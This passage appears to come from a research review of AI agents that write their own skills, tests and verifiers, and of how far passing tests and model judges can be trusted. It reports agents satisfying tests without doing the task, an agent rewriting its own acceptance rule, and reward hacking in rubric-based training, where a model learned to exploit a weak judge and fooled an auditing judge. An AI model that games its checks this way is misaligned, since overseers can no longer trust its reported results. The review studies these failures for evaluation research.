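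In one SkillEvolver failure, the practice task was less similar to the test task. The agent practised on a medical intake form and learned to leave a field empty if the case description did not mention it. The test task was a California small-claims court form, which has boxes that the applicant must mark "no". The agent passed all four trials without a skill but failed all five with the skill, even though 43 of the 47 individual checks still passed. A second round of practice made the rule firmer, because every score from the medical form confirmed it. Under Jiang and colleagues' definition, the fault lay in the condition C, which allowed a rule for medical forms to apply to legal ones.

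The advantage over human-written skills also depends on the model. SkillEvolver beat them by 13 points with Claude Opus 4.6 but fell 2 points short when Tao and colleagues ran it with GPT-6 Luna. Skill∞ still led by 5.3 points with another model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and by 3.6 points in another harness. *SkillAlchemy* (2026), another automatic skill-creation method, averaged 55.8% on SkillsBench across four setups, 1.5 points above human-curated skills. Its skills for media tasks captured the general procedure but often lost the specific steps and settings needed at the points where a job tends to go wrong.

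### An agent that tightened its own acceptance rule

With its original instructions, Skill∞ scored 55.9%, slightly below the human-curated skills. Revising the instructions added nearly 5 points overall, although scores fell in cybersecurity, natural science and industrial systems.

One revision changed the rule for accepting a new version of a skill. While practising on a 3D-scene task, the agent had accepted two new versions in a row even though the test kept reporting the same fault in the geometry. The second had only tied with the version before it. The agent then wrote a stricter rule, which accepts a tied version only when the record of the run shows progress on the fault that the change was meant to fix. The agent had accepted 83% of tied versions across the 83 tasks with the original instructions, and accepted 54% with the revised ones.

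Tao and colleagues credit much of the improvement to this stricter standard, but they did not test it separately from the other changes. The case is still relevant to the strongest version of the claim because an agent improved part of its own checking procedure. The agent relied on fixed tests to learn whether the new procedure worked, and the researchers deliberately kept the scoring out of its reach. They state that the method applies only where a program can compute reliable scores.

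*FreeEvolve* (2026) provides a cleaner comparison of instructions revised with and without the results of earlier attempts. A model rewrote a set of instructions for improving skills without seeing any results, and a separate process revised the same set using the outcomes of earlier attempts. The outcome-based version scored 6.9 points higher than the original on average, and it beat the blind rewrite in every environment tested.

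Successful runs can also help a weaker model. In *Learning by Doing* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 worked through customer-service tasks for a bank, and the system turned the verified runs into skills for smaller models, which raised their pass rates by 5 to 10 points. Since the skills came from a stronger model, this is closer to teaching than to self-extension.

### Self-written skills in finance

Results are more mixed when an agent writes skills without a trusted score to guide it. In *FinSkillBench*, Bek, Bok and Sun (2026) tested agents on investment tasks such as building a portfolio or estimating losses in a market crash. In one condition, the agent wrote one to three skills for itself, then loaded them and completed the task. Scores ran from 0 to 1.

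| Field | No skills | Self-written skills | Human-curated skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portfolio construction | 0.307 | 0.301 | 0.585 |
| Risk management | 0.269 | 0.303 | 0.486 |
| Analysis of company accounts | 0.458 | 0.454 | 0.512 |
| All | 0.366 | 0.371 | 0.528 |

The overall gain of 0.005 from self-written skills could be due to chance. The gain of 0.034 in risk management is probably real, since its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.018 to 0.049. With skills they wrote themselves, GPT-4.1 improved from 0.330 to 0.398, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 dropped from 0.534 to 0.488.

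Agents loaded their skills in 97.7% of these runs, so unopened skills cannot explain the weak results here, though they might in SkillsBench. But writing the skills doubled the number of tokens (the units of text that a model processes) used in a typical run, and the agent had only 12 turns to write its skills and finish the task.

The comparison with human-curated skills is uneven. The curated packages included tested programs for the difficult calculations, and the other agents had no access to these. Curated skills helped most in portfolio construction, where an agent needs an optimiser, and hardly at all with extracting figures from company filings. Much of their advantage may therefore come from having working software. Each agent also wrote its skills for a single task and never reused them, so the experiment tests whether writing down a procedure helps with the task at hand, and says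 little about building a library. (*Knowledge or Calculator?* (2026) reports the same figures, so it does not count as an independent confirmation.)

### Where unchecked skills helped

*SkillLearnBench* (Zhong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence against the modest version of the claim. It used 20 tasks with 100 variations in all. A model wrote skills after seeing one variation of a task, and an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6 then used those skills on all the variations.

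| Source of the skills | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No skills | 10.2% |
| Written in a single pass | 30.4% |
| Revised once after the model reviewed its own attempt | 31.1% |
| Revised with help from a teacher that had seen the human skills | 27.5% |
| Written with a structured skill-writing guide | 27.3% |
| Written by people | 74.5% |

Skills written in a single pass, without testing or feedback, tripled the agent's accuracy. They worked about as well on new variations of a task as on the one the model had seen, so they did not simply record its answers. Skills written by the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 also raised accuracy, to 30.3%, so the benefit did not depend on a stronger model writing for a weaker one.

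This seems to contradict SkillsBench, which supplied 17 of the 20 tasks in adapted form. Part of the explanation is that the researchers kept only tasks that an agent without skills usually failed and that human-written skills made solvable. A bad skill can't lower a 10% success rate by much, but a partly right one can raise it a lot. In SkillsBench, agents without skills passed 36% to 47% of the time, so a bad skill could make them fail many tasks they would otherwise have solved.

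Even so, unchecked skills lowered accuracy on some tasks. On a group of tasks involving organising files and running commands, accuracy fell from 16.7% without skills to 10.6% with skills written in a single pass and 4.2% with self-revised ones. The largest gains came in office tasks, such as writing offer letters and filling in forms, where accuracy rose from zero to 43.9% with a single pass and 53.5% after self-revision. Zhong and colleagues suggest that skills help where work follows a clear, repeatable procedure and can hurt when a task does not fit the template.

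At least 98.9% of the self-written skills from each automatic method contained only written instructions, whereas a third of the human-written ones included scripts. A model that writes only instructions has no script to run as a check.

In a longer experiment on the office tasks, Zhong and colleagues ran the revision process for four rounds. When the model reviewed only its own attempts, accuracy rose briefly after the first revision and then fell sharply. With the teacher's help, accuracy rose through all four rounds. The teacher could draw on the human-written skills, so it supplied missing knowledge as well as judging what had gone wrong. In the main comparison, however, the teacher's help gave slightly worse results on average than self-review, partly because the agent used fewer of the resulting skills.

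The same drift could affect agents that keep notes instead of skills. Agentic Context Engineering, described by Zhang and colleagues, maintains a playbook of advice through repeated small edits. It builds on an earlier memory system called Dynamic Cheatsheet. Whether such edits add up to an improvement probably depends on what the agent learns from outside between edits.

### Skills tested by their author

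Tests that an agent writes itself fall between a trusted score and no check at all. *MUSE-Autoskill* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that writes such tests for skills containing code. A skill that comes with tests must pass them before the agent can store it. Written advice and code without tests go through a weaker check based on trial runs and the record of the task that produced them. When a check fails, the agent reads the error and repairs the skill.

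On 75 SkillsBench tasks, this agent scored 46.95% without skills, 53.42% with skills it wrote itself and 59.67% with human-written ones. Its own skills therefore raised its score about half as much as the human-written ones did. The self-written skills also worked for a different agent, Hermes, which scored 51.90% with them and 48.02% with human-written skills.

Lin and colleagues also report that self-written skills scored 85.24%, against 81.17% for human-written ones, on the tasks that their agent's skills successfully covered. Those tasks were easier than the rest, since the human-written skills scored more than 20 points higher on them than on the full set. An agent that could tell in advance which tasks it would cover well might use its own skills for those and ask a person to write skills for the rest, but the score on the full set is a better guide to what the agent can do alone. These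 scores also don't isolate the effect of testing, because the agent keeps notes on how each skill has performed and consults them when reusing it.

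## Studies of how far passing tests can be trusted

The tests that agents write for their skills are usually unit tests, like those in most programming benchmarks. A pass shows only that the code gave the expected results on the inputs tested, but an agent that stores the code as a skill assumes it will also work on other inputs.

### How a wrong function passes

This function should return the positive numbers in a list:

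```python
def positive_only(numbers):
    return [int(n) for n in numbers if int(n) > 0]

# Both tests pass
assert positive_only([-1, 2, -4, 5, 6]) == [2, 5, 6]
assert positive_only([3, 0, -5]) == [3]

# Returns [2], but the right answer is [0.5, 2.7]
positive_only([-1.2, 0.5, 2.7])
```

The function converts every number to a whole number, so it drops 0.5 and turns 2.7 into 2. It would also pass a thousand more tests that use only whole numbers. The example simplifies a real error that Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan found in a model's solution to a standard programming problem (*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, 2024).

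An author who took "numbers" to mean whole numbers would probably test the function only with whole numbers, just as the agent that assumed millimetres would probably have used them in its test file. The author also decides what the right answers are. If the author thinks zero counts as positive, a function that keeps zero will pass the tests and one that correctly leaves it out will fail.

A narrow test can also lead an agent to write a narrow fix. *SWE-Doctor* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a bug in Django, a framework for building websites, that made administration pages show Chinese characters as codes such as `\u4e2d`. The bug affected both an editable form and a read-only page, but a model wrote a test only for the form. The agent fixed the form, saw the test pass and submitted its work with the read-only page still broken.

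### Tests that models write for their own code

In *Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation*, Chen, Tao and colleagues (2025) had four models attempt almost 1,000 programming problems and write ten tests for each. When a program failed a test, the model saw the details of the failure and revised the program. For comparison, the researchers repeated the process with the benchmark's own tests. The table shows the share of correct programs on HumanEval+, a set of 164 short problems with thorough tests.

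| Model | Before revision | After two revisions using the benchmark's tests | After two revisions using its own tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 92.1% | 85.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89.0% | 94.5% | 79.3% |
| Llama 3 70B | 73.8% | 81.7% | 67.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 81.7% | 84.1% | 75.6% |

All four models made their programs worse by revising them against tests they had written themselves. They usually chose valid inputs but often predicted the wrong outputs. About 90% of GPT-4o's expected outputs were right, but only 59% of the problems had all their expected outputs right. If the mistakes were spread at random, a set of ten tests would be entirely right only about 35% of the time. So the mistakes clustered on certain problems, as they would if the model misread a problem and repeated the misreading in several tests.

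These tests did the most harm on easy problems, where most programs were already correct. Suppose a set of tests fails 40% of correct programs and 80% of wrong ones. If 90 of 100 programs are correct, 36 correct programs and only 8 wrong ones go back for revision. If 40 are correct, 16 correct programs and 48 wrong ones go back, so revision has a better chance of helping.

Results on LiveCodeBench, a set of harder competition problems, partly fit this explanation. GPT-4o's score rose from 46.0% to 49.1% when the feedback included only the fact that its program had failed, and to 48.0% when it also included the details of the failure. Claude 3.5 Sonnet stayed at 55.8% without the details but fell to 49.3% with them, probably because a model given a wrong expected output tries to match it. The two weaker models did worse with either kind of feedback.

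The researchers also let models see how a program's variables changed as it ran, without telling them the expected output or whether the program had passed. This raised GPT-4o's score slightly on both easy and hard problems. The tests the models wrote were still useful for choosing inputs, even though their expected outputs were unreliable.

These models are now old. Newer agents don't have to follow their test results, and they often work on whole projects. SWE-bench Verified, the usual benchmark for this work, has 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. An agent receives a project's code and a description of a problem, then writes a patch (a set of edits). Hidden tests check whether the patch fixes the problem without breaking what already worked.

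Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, analysed 5,000 attempts at these tasks. GPT-5.2 wrote new test files for 2.4% of tasks and solved 71.8%, while Kimi K2 Thinking wrote them for 97.6% and solved 63.4%. This comparison is weak evidence about the value of tests because the models differ in many other ways. The researchers therefore changed the instructions of four models to encourage or discourage new test files. This changed whether the agents wrote them on 37% to 93% of tasks, depending on the model. The number of solved tasks changed by at most 13 out of 500, and none of the changes was statistically significant.

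The agents may still have needed to check their work. The count covered only new test files, and an agent can also run the project's existing tests or try out a line of code. The new files contained more commands that printed values than statements that checked a condition, so agents were often using them to see what the code did.

Before finding a way to make generated tests more useful, Guo and colleagues gave an agent tests from three specialised test-writing systems and told it to make them pass. On 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks, the agent solved 71, 71 and 73 with these tests, and 74 when it wrote its own. The differences are small enough to be due to chance, but the specialised systems brought no large gain.

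They then built an agent that writes a separate test for each requirement in the problem description. It runs the tests in a debugger, a tool for inspecting a program as it runs, and records where the fault seems to be and which values look wrong. It uses this record to write its patch. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark, the agent solved an average of 59.4% of the tasks tested, 8 to 9 points more than two other agents.

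Guo and colleagues removed each part in turn to measure its contribution. Testing each requirement separately helped mainly when the tests were sound, while the debugger's record helped mainly when the tests were faulty and would have failed even a correct patch. A faulty test can therefore help an agent find a bug, although it would be a poor basis for deciding which changes to keep.

### Audits of benchmark tests

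Human-written tests also contain many errors. For *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), OpenAI had 93 software developers review 1,699 tasks from the original SWE-bench. They flagged 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions. In one task, the hidden test required a warning with exact wording that the problem description did not include. OpenAI removed 68.3% of the tasks for such tests or other faults and drew the 500 in SWE-bench Verified from the rest. Three developers reviewed each task, and one serious objection was enough to remove it, so OpenAI probably discarded some good tasks.

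Some of the remaining tests accepted wrong solutions. In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write extra tests for each task. They ran these on the original human fix and on agents' patches that had passed the existing tests, then reviewed by hand the cases where the results differed. They found inadequate tests in 26 of the 500 tasks. Of the 584 passing patches that agents had submitted for those tasks, 92 were wrong.

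One task required seaborn, a library for drawing charts, to fit a curve to data with missing values. The original test used data with values missing from both x and y. An agent's patch removed the missing values from each list separately and stopped with an error if the lists then had different lengths. It passed the original test but failed when values were missing only from x. Yu and colleagues could detect an inadequate set of tests only if somebody had submitted an incorrect patch that passed it, so there may be more than the 26 they found.

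OpenAI later audited 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026). For example, one test imported a function called `get_annotation`, so it failed any correct patch that did not use that name. The 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model often failed. But the faulty tasks, about 82 in total, make up 16% of the full 500, more than the 5–10% that Epoch AI, a research organisation, had estimated.

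OpenAI then recommended SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 after auditing that benchmark too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken.

| Audit | Tasks examined | Tests that may reject valid solutions | Tests that accept wrong or incomplete ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original SWE-bench, OpenAI, 2024 | 1,699 | 61.1% | Not reported |
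| SWE-bench Verified, Yu and colleagues, 2025 | 500 | Not examined | 5.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI, February 2026 | 138 often-failed tasks | 54.3% | Not reported |
| SWE-bench Pro, OpenAI, July 2026 | 731 | Not reported separately | 4.1% (AI-assisted review) or 9.4% (human reviewers) |

False rejections seem much more common than false acceptances, but the audits also looked much harder for false rejections. A developer can often spot an unfair requirement by reading a test, while a false acceptance may be found only when somebody writes a wrong solution that passes. An audit of tasks that models fail will also miss tests that are too easy to pass. If false rejections are in fact more common, that would be fairly good news for an agent building a skill library, because discarding a good skill usually does less harm than keeping a bad one.

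A pass is also weaker evidence of a model's ability if the model has seen the answer. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce details of some SWE-bench Verified tasks or their solutions. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered nearly impossible to solve from the description alone. For one of these, the hidden tests required a setting that the description didn't mention, and the model recalled it from Django's release notes. The patch was correct, but this kind of recall would probably not work on a company's private code.

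### Whether maintainers would accept the patches

A patch can pass sound tests and still be unsuitable for use. In March 2026, METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, published a study of how often this happens. It recruited four active maintainers (the people who decide which changes enter a project) from three projects in SWE-bench Verified. They reviewed 296 patches, written by five AI models for 95 tasks, and said whether they would accept each one. The newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5.

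METR mixed in 47 human-written patches, and the maintainers did not know who had written each patch. The projects had already accepted all 47, but the maintainers accepted only 68% of them this time. METR adjusted for this inconsistency by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%.

Even with this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests. The models' acceptance scores were on average 24 percentage points below their test scores. Acceptance scores also seemed to be improving more slowly than test scores, but METR considers this weak evidence because the result depends on which models are included.

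The maintainers rejected some patches for failing to solve the problem or breaking other code, but others for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions, so the figure of one half doesn't measure how often the tests accepted wrong code. METR found that from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, many patches improved from failing the tests to having only poor code quality. An agent could safely keep an untidy script for its own use if the script gave the right answers, but untidy code would matter more if other skills had to build on it.

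METR warns against reading the result as a limit on what agents can do. Each agent had one attempt and no chance to respond to a review, whereas human developers usually revise their work. Better instructions might fix many of the problems. The maintainers also lacked the automatic checks they normally use, and may have recognised some of the human patches. METR assumed that maintainers would reject any patch that failed the tests. This assumption probably made little difference, because maintainers who reviewed 31 such patches found a valid one for only 1 of 27 tasks.

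METR's earlier *Research Update*, from August 2025, reached a similar result with far fewer patches. It tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken human developers 1.3 hours on average. The agent passed the hidden tests in 38% of its attempts (± 19 percentage points). METR's staff then reviewed 15 patches and found none ready to use.

Only four of those 15 had passed the tests. One of the four had a fault in its main function, three had inadequate documentation, and all four lacked adequate tests of their own. METR notes that both projects have unusually high standards and that it used a basic agent. With so few passing patches, the study can show that this problem occurs, but not how common it is.

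Agents also sometimes satisfy a test without doing the task it was meant to check.

### Why more attempts find more false passes

A common way to use a test is to keep generating programs until one passes. If the test never accepts a wrong program, more attempts can only help. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan show that an imperfect test limits the accuracy of this method, no matter how many attempts the model makes.

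As with the skill library, where proposing more skills left the share of bad ones unchanged, making more attempts does not make an accepted program more likely to be right. If 5% of attempts are right and pass the tests, and another 5% are wrong but also pass, an accepted program is right half the time.

Across a set of tasks, the share of passing programs that are correct falls as the number of attempts grows. A model solves the easy tasks quickly, so later attempts go to the hard ones, where a passing program is more likely to be wrong. Suppose a model gets half its attempts right on 50 easy tasks and 1% right on 50 hard ones, and the test accepts 5% of wrong programs.

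| Attempts allowed per task | Right programs accepted | Wrong programs accepted | Share of accepted programs that are wrong | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.5 | 3.7 | 13% | 21.8 |
| 10 | 51.4 | 21.5 | 29% | 29.9 |
| 100 | 56.0 | 43.9 | 44% | 12.1 |

Going from 10 attempts to 100 adds fewer than five correct programs and more than 22 wrong ones. If the harm from a wrong program equals the benefit of a correct one, the model should stop well before 100 attempts.

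Stroebl and colleagues had models attempt the short programming problems in HumanEval and MBPP many times. They took the programs that passed the original tests and ran them through much larger sets of tests to find those that were wrong. Weaker models had a higher share of wrong programs among those that passed the original tests. For some of these models, the share was so high that even unlimited attempts would not match GPT-4o's accuracy on a single attempt.

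The researchers also calculated the best number of attempts for four models. When a wrong program did four times as much harm as a right one did good, the best number was five or fewer, even if computing was free. When the harm was great enough, the best choice was not to use the model. The share of wrong programs rose steeply with more attempts for some models and slowly for others, and the researchers could not explain why.

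This is good evidence that the quality of a check limits the gain and that extra attempts can't make up for a poor check. The effect may differ in size today, since the experiments used older models and short problems. They also used human-written tests, and Stroebl and colleagues suggest that model-written tests could make the problem worse. Their method stopped at the first program that passed and never revised it, so the limit applies to repeated attempts with a fixed test, and improving the test raises it.

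### Repairing errors that appear later

An agent can tolerate a weak test if it finds and repairs the errors that get through. The earlier library had 27 correct skills and 14 wrong ones, so it was 66% correct. Suppose that each use of a wrong skill has a 10% chance of causing a visible failure, after which the agent removes the skill. Once the agent has used every skill 20 times, fewer than two wrong skills should remain on average, and the library will be about 94% correct. The library improves without any change to the original test because use serves as a second test. The agent can also turn each failure into a new test to keep the same error from returning.

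In the seaborn task, for example, an agent's patch exposed a case missing from the tests, and Yu and colleagues wrote a test to cover it. Generating the extra tests cost an average of $1.60 per task in model fees. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* notes that better models have made faults in tests easier to find. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Veritas* that other benchmarks have also gone through cycles of release, outside audit and repair.

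A patch that passes its tests but is not finished can still be a useful starting point, because repairing it may take less work than starting again. In METR's 18-task study, staff estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to make a passing patch ready to use, about a third of the time the original work had taken. The estimates were rough, covered four patches, and came from people who did not maintain the projects.

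This approach works only if the errors become visible. Someone will soon notice a scan script that gives a mass 1,000 times too large, but may never notice one that is 3% out because of a small hole, in which case the script stays in the library however often it is used. Yu and colleagues could compare agents' patches with a correct human fix, but an agent doing a new task usually doesn't have one. Even after a visible failure, the agent has to trace the fault to the right skill, which is harder when several skills depend on one another.

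A weak test is good enough only if the damage from the errors it misses can also be reversed. The machine shop can correct a quotation before sending it. But if a program with a security flaw goes into use, an attacker may find the flaw before anyone fixes it, so the program needs a stronger check before it is used.

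## Attempts to build checks for tasks that come without one

A programming project usually has tests, and the machine shop has scales, but many tasks, such as writing a report from a folder of documents or answering a patient's question, come with no check. If agents could write good checks for these tasks, they could extend their own capabilities further. But an agent's check can be wrong, so the check itself has to be tested. DeepSeekMath-V2 used experts' scores for this, Weaver used a few labelled questions, and CoEvoSkills used hidden tests.

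### Writing a check before anyone attempts the task

Veritas, which Zhang and colleagues presented in November 2026, is a harness for writing verifiers. An agent receives a task description and the starting files or database, but no reference solution, official tests or attempts at the task. It writes a program that inspects what an attempt leaves behind and returns pass or fail. The researchers then run this program on attempts whose official verdicts they know and measure how well its verdicts match the official ones.

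Ordinary coding agents have difficulty writing verifiers for these tasks. They often assume that the verifier will have access to everything they can see while writing it. Task descriptions also leave out rules that people in the trade take for granted, such as confirming with a customer before issuing a refund. And an agent can't test its verifier on attempts that don't exist yet.

Veritas gives the agent a list of the evidence the verifier will receive, and an instruction to trust a database record over anything said in a conversation. It also provides a searchable library of 19,603 rules from finance, law, airlines and banking, and nine short principles for writing verifiers. One principle is that a correct attempt must pass even if it takes an unexpected form.

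The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for matches that would occur by chance:

κ = (share of matching verdicts − share expected by chance) / (1 − share expected by chance).

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If half the attempts are right and the verifier passes half of all attempts, 90% agreement gives a kappa of 0.8. The researchers counted a missing verdict as wrong. They used the same model, GLM-5.2, in seven ordinary harnesses and in Veritas.

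| Benchmark | Seven ordinary harnesses | Veritas |
|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench (simulated customer service) | 0.16 to 0.73 | 0.79 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 0.40 to 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | −0.04 to 0.39 | 0.47 |
| TB-Science (scientific command-line tasks) | −0.20 to 0.47 | 0.55 |

The wide range across ordinary harnesses shows that the quality of a check depends on much more than the model. However, the researchers developed Veritas on the τ²-bench and SWE-bench tasks in this table, so the two terminal benchmarks they added later are a fairer test. Veritas also did worse than OpenAI's own harness on all three execution-scored benchmarks where the researchers could compare the two with GPT-5.6-sol.

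In one TB-Science task, the agent has to write a method for locating damage in a plate from ultrasonic signals. The starting files include a placeholder that always answers with the centre of the plate. An ordinary harness produced a verifier that used only signals from an undamaged plate and checked that the answer was a point on the plate, so the placeholder passed. With Veritas, the agent built a verifier that simulated damage at three known points and required answers within 3 cm. The placeholder failed and the reference method passed. The simulation provided known answers to check against, much as artificial scans could for the mass script.

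### Checks that are too strict

Most of these verifiers' errors were false rejections. On Terminal-Bench, the Veritas verifiers passed the reference solution for only 45% of tasks, but they rejected 89% of faulty versions of it and 97% of attempts that did nothing. More information could make the verifiers stricter. When the agent had the evidence list and the rules but not the writing principles, it added more requirements and rejected more correct attempts, and its kappa on τ²-bench fell from 0.79 to 0.25.

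Official verifiers, by contrast, tend to accept attempts they should reject. For 33 τ²-bench tasks, the official verifier accepted an attempt with a missing step or a slightly wrong detail, and for 23 others it gave full marks to an agent that did nothing. The researchers left these tasks out of their comparison.

For a skill library, a verifier that is too strict is usually safer than one that is too lenient. With these error rates, if half the candidate skills were good, about 80% of those accepted would be good, but the agent would discard more than half of the good candidates. Trying again may not recover the lost skills, because a verifier that rejects the reference solution probably checks for something the task doesn't require. These figures are rough because the researchers made most of the faulty attempts by damaging correct ones, and real mistakes may be harder to detect.

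Veritas can write a verifier for a task without having the answer, but its design draws on earlier outside judgements. Most of its rules come from rubrics for professional work, and the airline and banking rules come from other τ²-bench tasks and the titles of the benchmark's policy documents. The researchers also ran a loop to improve Veritas itself, which kept an edit only if it brought the verifiers closer to the official verdicts on validation tasks. The loop tried 32 edits, 12 proposed by models and the rest designed by the researchers, and kept four. Two became general writing principles, and the others changed how the agent delivered verifiers on two benchmarks outside the main comparison. Veritas therefore still needs an outside signal, but uses it to check the system that writes the verifiers rather than to check each task. The researchers have not yet tested whether these verifiers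 help an agent improve itself.

### Learning from errors the verifier missed

A verifier can also improve by learning from its own failures. *VeriHarness* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) has a model check its own work on long office tasks, such as building a financial model or answering a legal question from a folder of files. The model attempts each task ten times. One session then searches the files for evidence to settle the points on which the attempts disagree, and another looks for errors in the points on which all ten agree. A third session reads both sets of findings, chooses the best attempt and revises it. None of these sessions has access to the reference answers or the grader's rubric.

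Agreement between attempts was a poor guide to correctness. On tasks in banking, consulting and law, when all ten of Claude Opus 4.8's attempts gave the same value, it was wrong 34% of the time. When the attempts disagreed, at least one was right 74% of the time, but the most common answer was right only 47% of the time.

| Method, average score on five benchmarks | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Opus 4.8 |
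|---|---|---|
| A single attempt | 47.2 | 49.6 |
| Majority vote | 47.5 | 50.4 |
| Same model with access to the files, but no set procedure | 49.4 | 51.6 |
| VeriHarness, choosing an attempt | 51.6 | 53.7 |
| VeriHarness, choosing and revising | 53.4 | 56.1 |
| Perfect choice among the ten attempts | 62.7 | 63.1 |

When VeriHarness only chose an attempt, its generation-verification gap was just over 4 points with either model. Its selection shortfall was 11.1 points with Gemini and 9.4 with Claude, so it still missed most of the available improvement.

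VeriHarness uses a library of checking skills, each describing a common kind of failure and how to look for it. People wrote the original 18 skills. The researchers then let Claude Opus 4.8 build libraries from its failures on about three quarters of the tasks, and tested those libraries on the rest. A library that started empty improved scores by 11.0 points on the professional tasks and 5.7 on spreadsheets, more than the human-written library did on either. Starting from the human-written library worked better still, raising that library's scores by 6.8 and 3.7 points. The researchers don't report whether these differences are statistically significant.

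The outside signal was the benchmark's grader, which marked each item on the development tasks. In separate runs on the two benchmarks, the model added an instruction not to take a recalculation's agreement with the ten attempts as confirmation. It could learn this because the grader had marked some values wrong after the verifier confirmed them. Without the grader, those cases would have looked like successes. Zhang and colleagues say nobody has yet shown improvement without such feedback.

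Errors shared by every attempt remained hard to find. With Claude on the professional tasks, choosing an attempt added 6.1 points where the ten attempts disagreed but only 0.6 where they gave the same answer. In about 70% of the shared errors that survived, the verifier had checked an earlier step, found it correct and missed a mistake in a later step. A verifier for the scan script could likewise confirm the volume without checking the density.

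### Training against written rubrics

An answer to a patient may leave no file or calculation to check. Researchers can still score it against a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a model write 7 to 20 criteria for each medical or scientific question, with a weight for each. The model in training writes 16 answers to the question, and a judge model decides which criteria each answer meets. The reward is

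r = (total weight of the criteria met) / (total weight of all criteria).

Training makes answers with above-average rewards more likely. An ordinary pass/fail test is a rubric with one criterion. In the version that worked best, the judge read the whole rubric and gave a single score instead of adding up the weights.

The researchers tested several reward methods on HealthBench, a set of health conversations that come with rubrics written by doctors.

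| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Judge's overall rating, with no rubric | 23.9% |
| Judge's comparison with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Model-written rubric, using a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |

Rubrics written without a reference answer produced about two thirds of the best method's improvement over a plain rating, which suggests that a model can write useful criteria without being told the answer. But the trained model had only 7 billion parameters, and stronger models wrote the rubrics and judged its answers, so much of the outside signal came from them.

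Two later projects used a frozen copy of the starting model as the judge. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained a model to plan research. Other models extracted a research goal and a rubric from each of thousands of published papers, and only the judge saw the rubric. In 225 hours of review, machine-learning experts preferred the trained model's plans for 70% of goals and approved 84% of the rubrics. No expert had to grade the training plans, but the rubrics contained knowledge that human researchers had already published.

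The other project, *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026), trained a small model to write short stories. The frozen judge compared two stories at a time on a single criterion, such as plot or character, and a story's reward was the share of comparisons it won. Training on one criterion improved overall quality for about 100 steps and then reduced it, even as the score on that criterion kept rising. The researchers therefore added a new criterion every 100 steps and kept the old ones at lower weights. Professional annotators preferred the trained model's stories 70.5% of the time. The same method improved the model's HealthBench score by 14.6%. People still supplied the criteria, and the 13 used for health came from HealthBench's own rubrics.

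Motwani and colleagues also show what the gain from a judge depends on. When the judge picks the better of two answers,

gap = (average difference in quality between the answers) × (judge's skill).

If a judge prefers the better answer with the same probability q on every pair, the gap simplifies to the average difference between the two answers times (q − ½). For example, if the answers differ by 20 points on average and q is 70%, the gap is 4 points. During training, either factor can fall to zero, and (q − ½) turns negative if the model finds bad answers that the judge prefers.

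### Auditing the gains

A rising rubric score is weak evidence of better quality, because training optimizes that score directly. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) therefore describes an audit that tests the model every 20 training steps on tasks unlike those in training. The training judge and a stronger judge from another model family both grade each answer. If their scores diverge, the model is probably learning to score well with the training judge rather than to give better answers.

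In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) used a panel of three leading models to audit training on medical and scientific questions. At regular intervals, the panel rechecked the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge on medical questions, the share that all three panel models rejected rose from 39% to 65%. A typical mistake was to give credit for a two-part criterion when the answer covered only one part. With a stronger judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21% and showed no upward trend. Gunjal and colleagues had used GPT-4o-mini both to train their models and to score their main results, so some of their gains may come from its grading mistakes.

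The stronger judge still couldn't make up for a poor rubric. The panel preferred the trained model's medical answers on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when it didn't. The trained model's answers were more complete but longer, less relevant and less accurate. It's much easier to list what an answer should mention than every way it could go wrong, and about 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded answers for including something, while less than 9% penalised errors or unwanted content.

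This result conflicts with the human preferences for the trained research plans and stories. Differences in training may explain the conflict, since Goel and colleagues limited the length of the plans and Motwani's team kept changing the criteria. In addition, the panel consisted of models, which may have their own biases. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of unreliable verifiers, describes a case where a trained model's outputs also fooled the stronger judge meant to audit it. Because an audit by another model can fail too, the human comparisons carry more weight.

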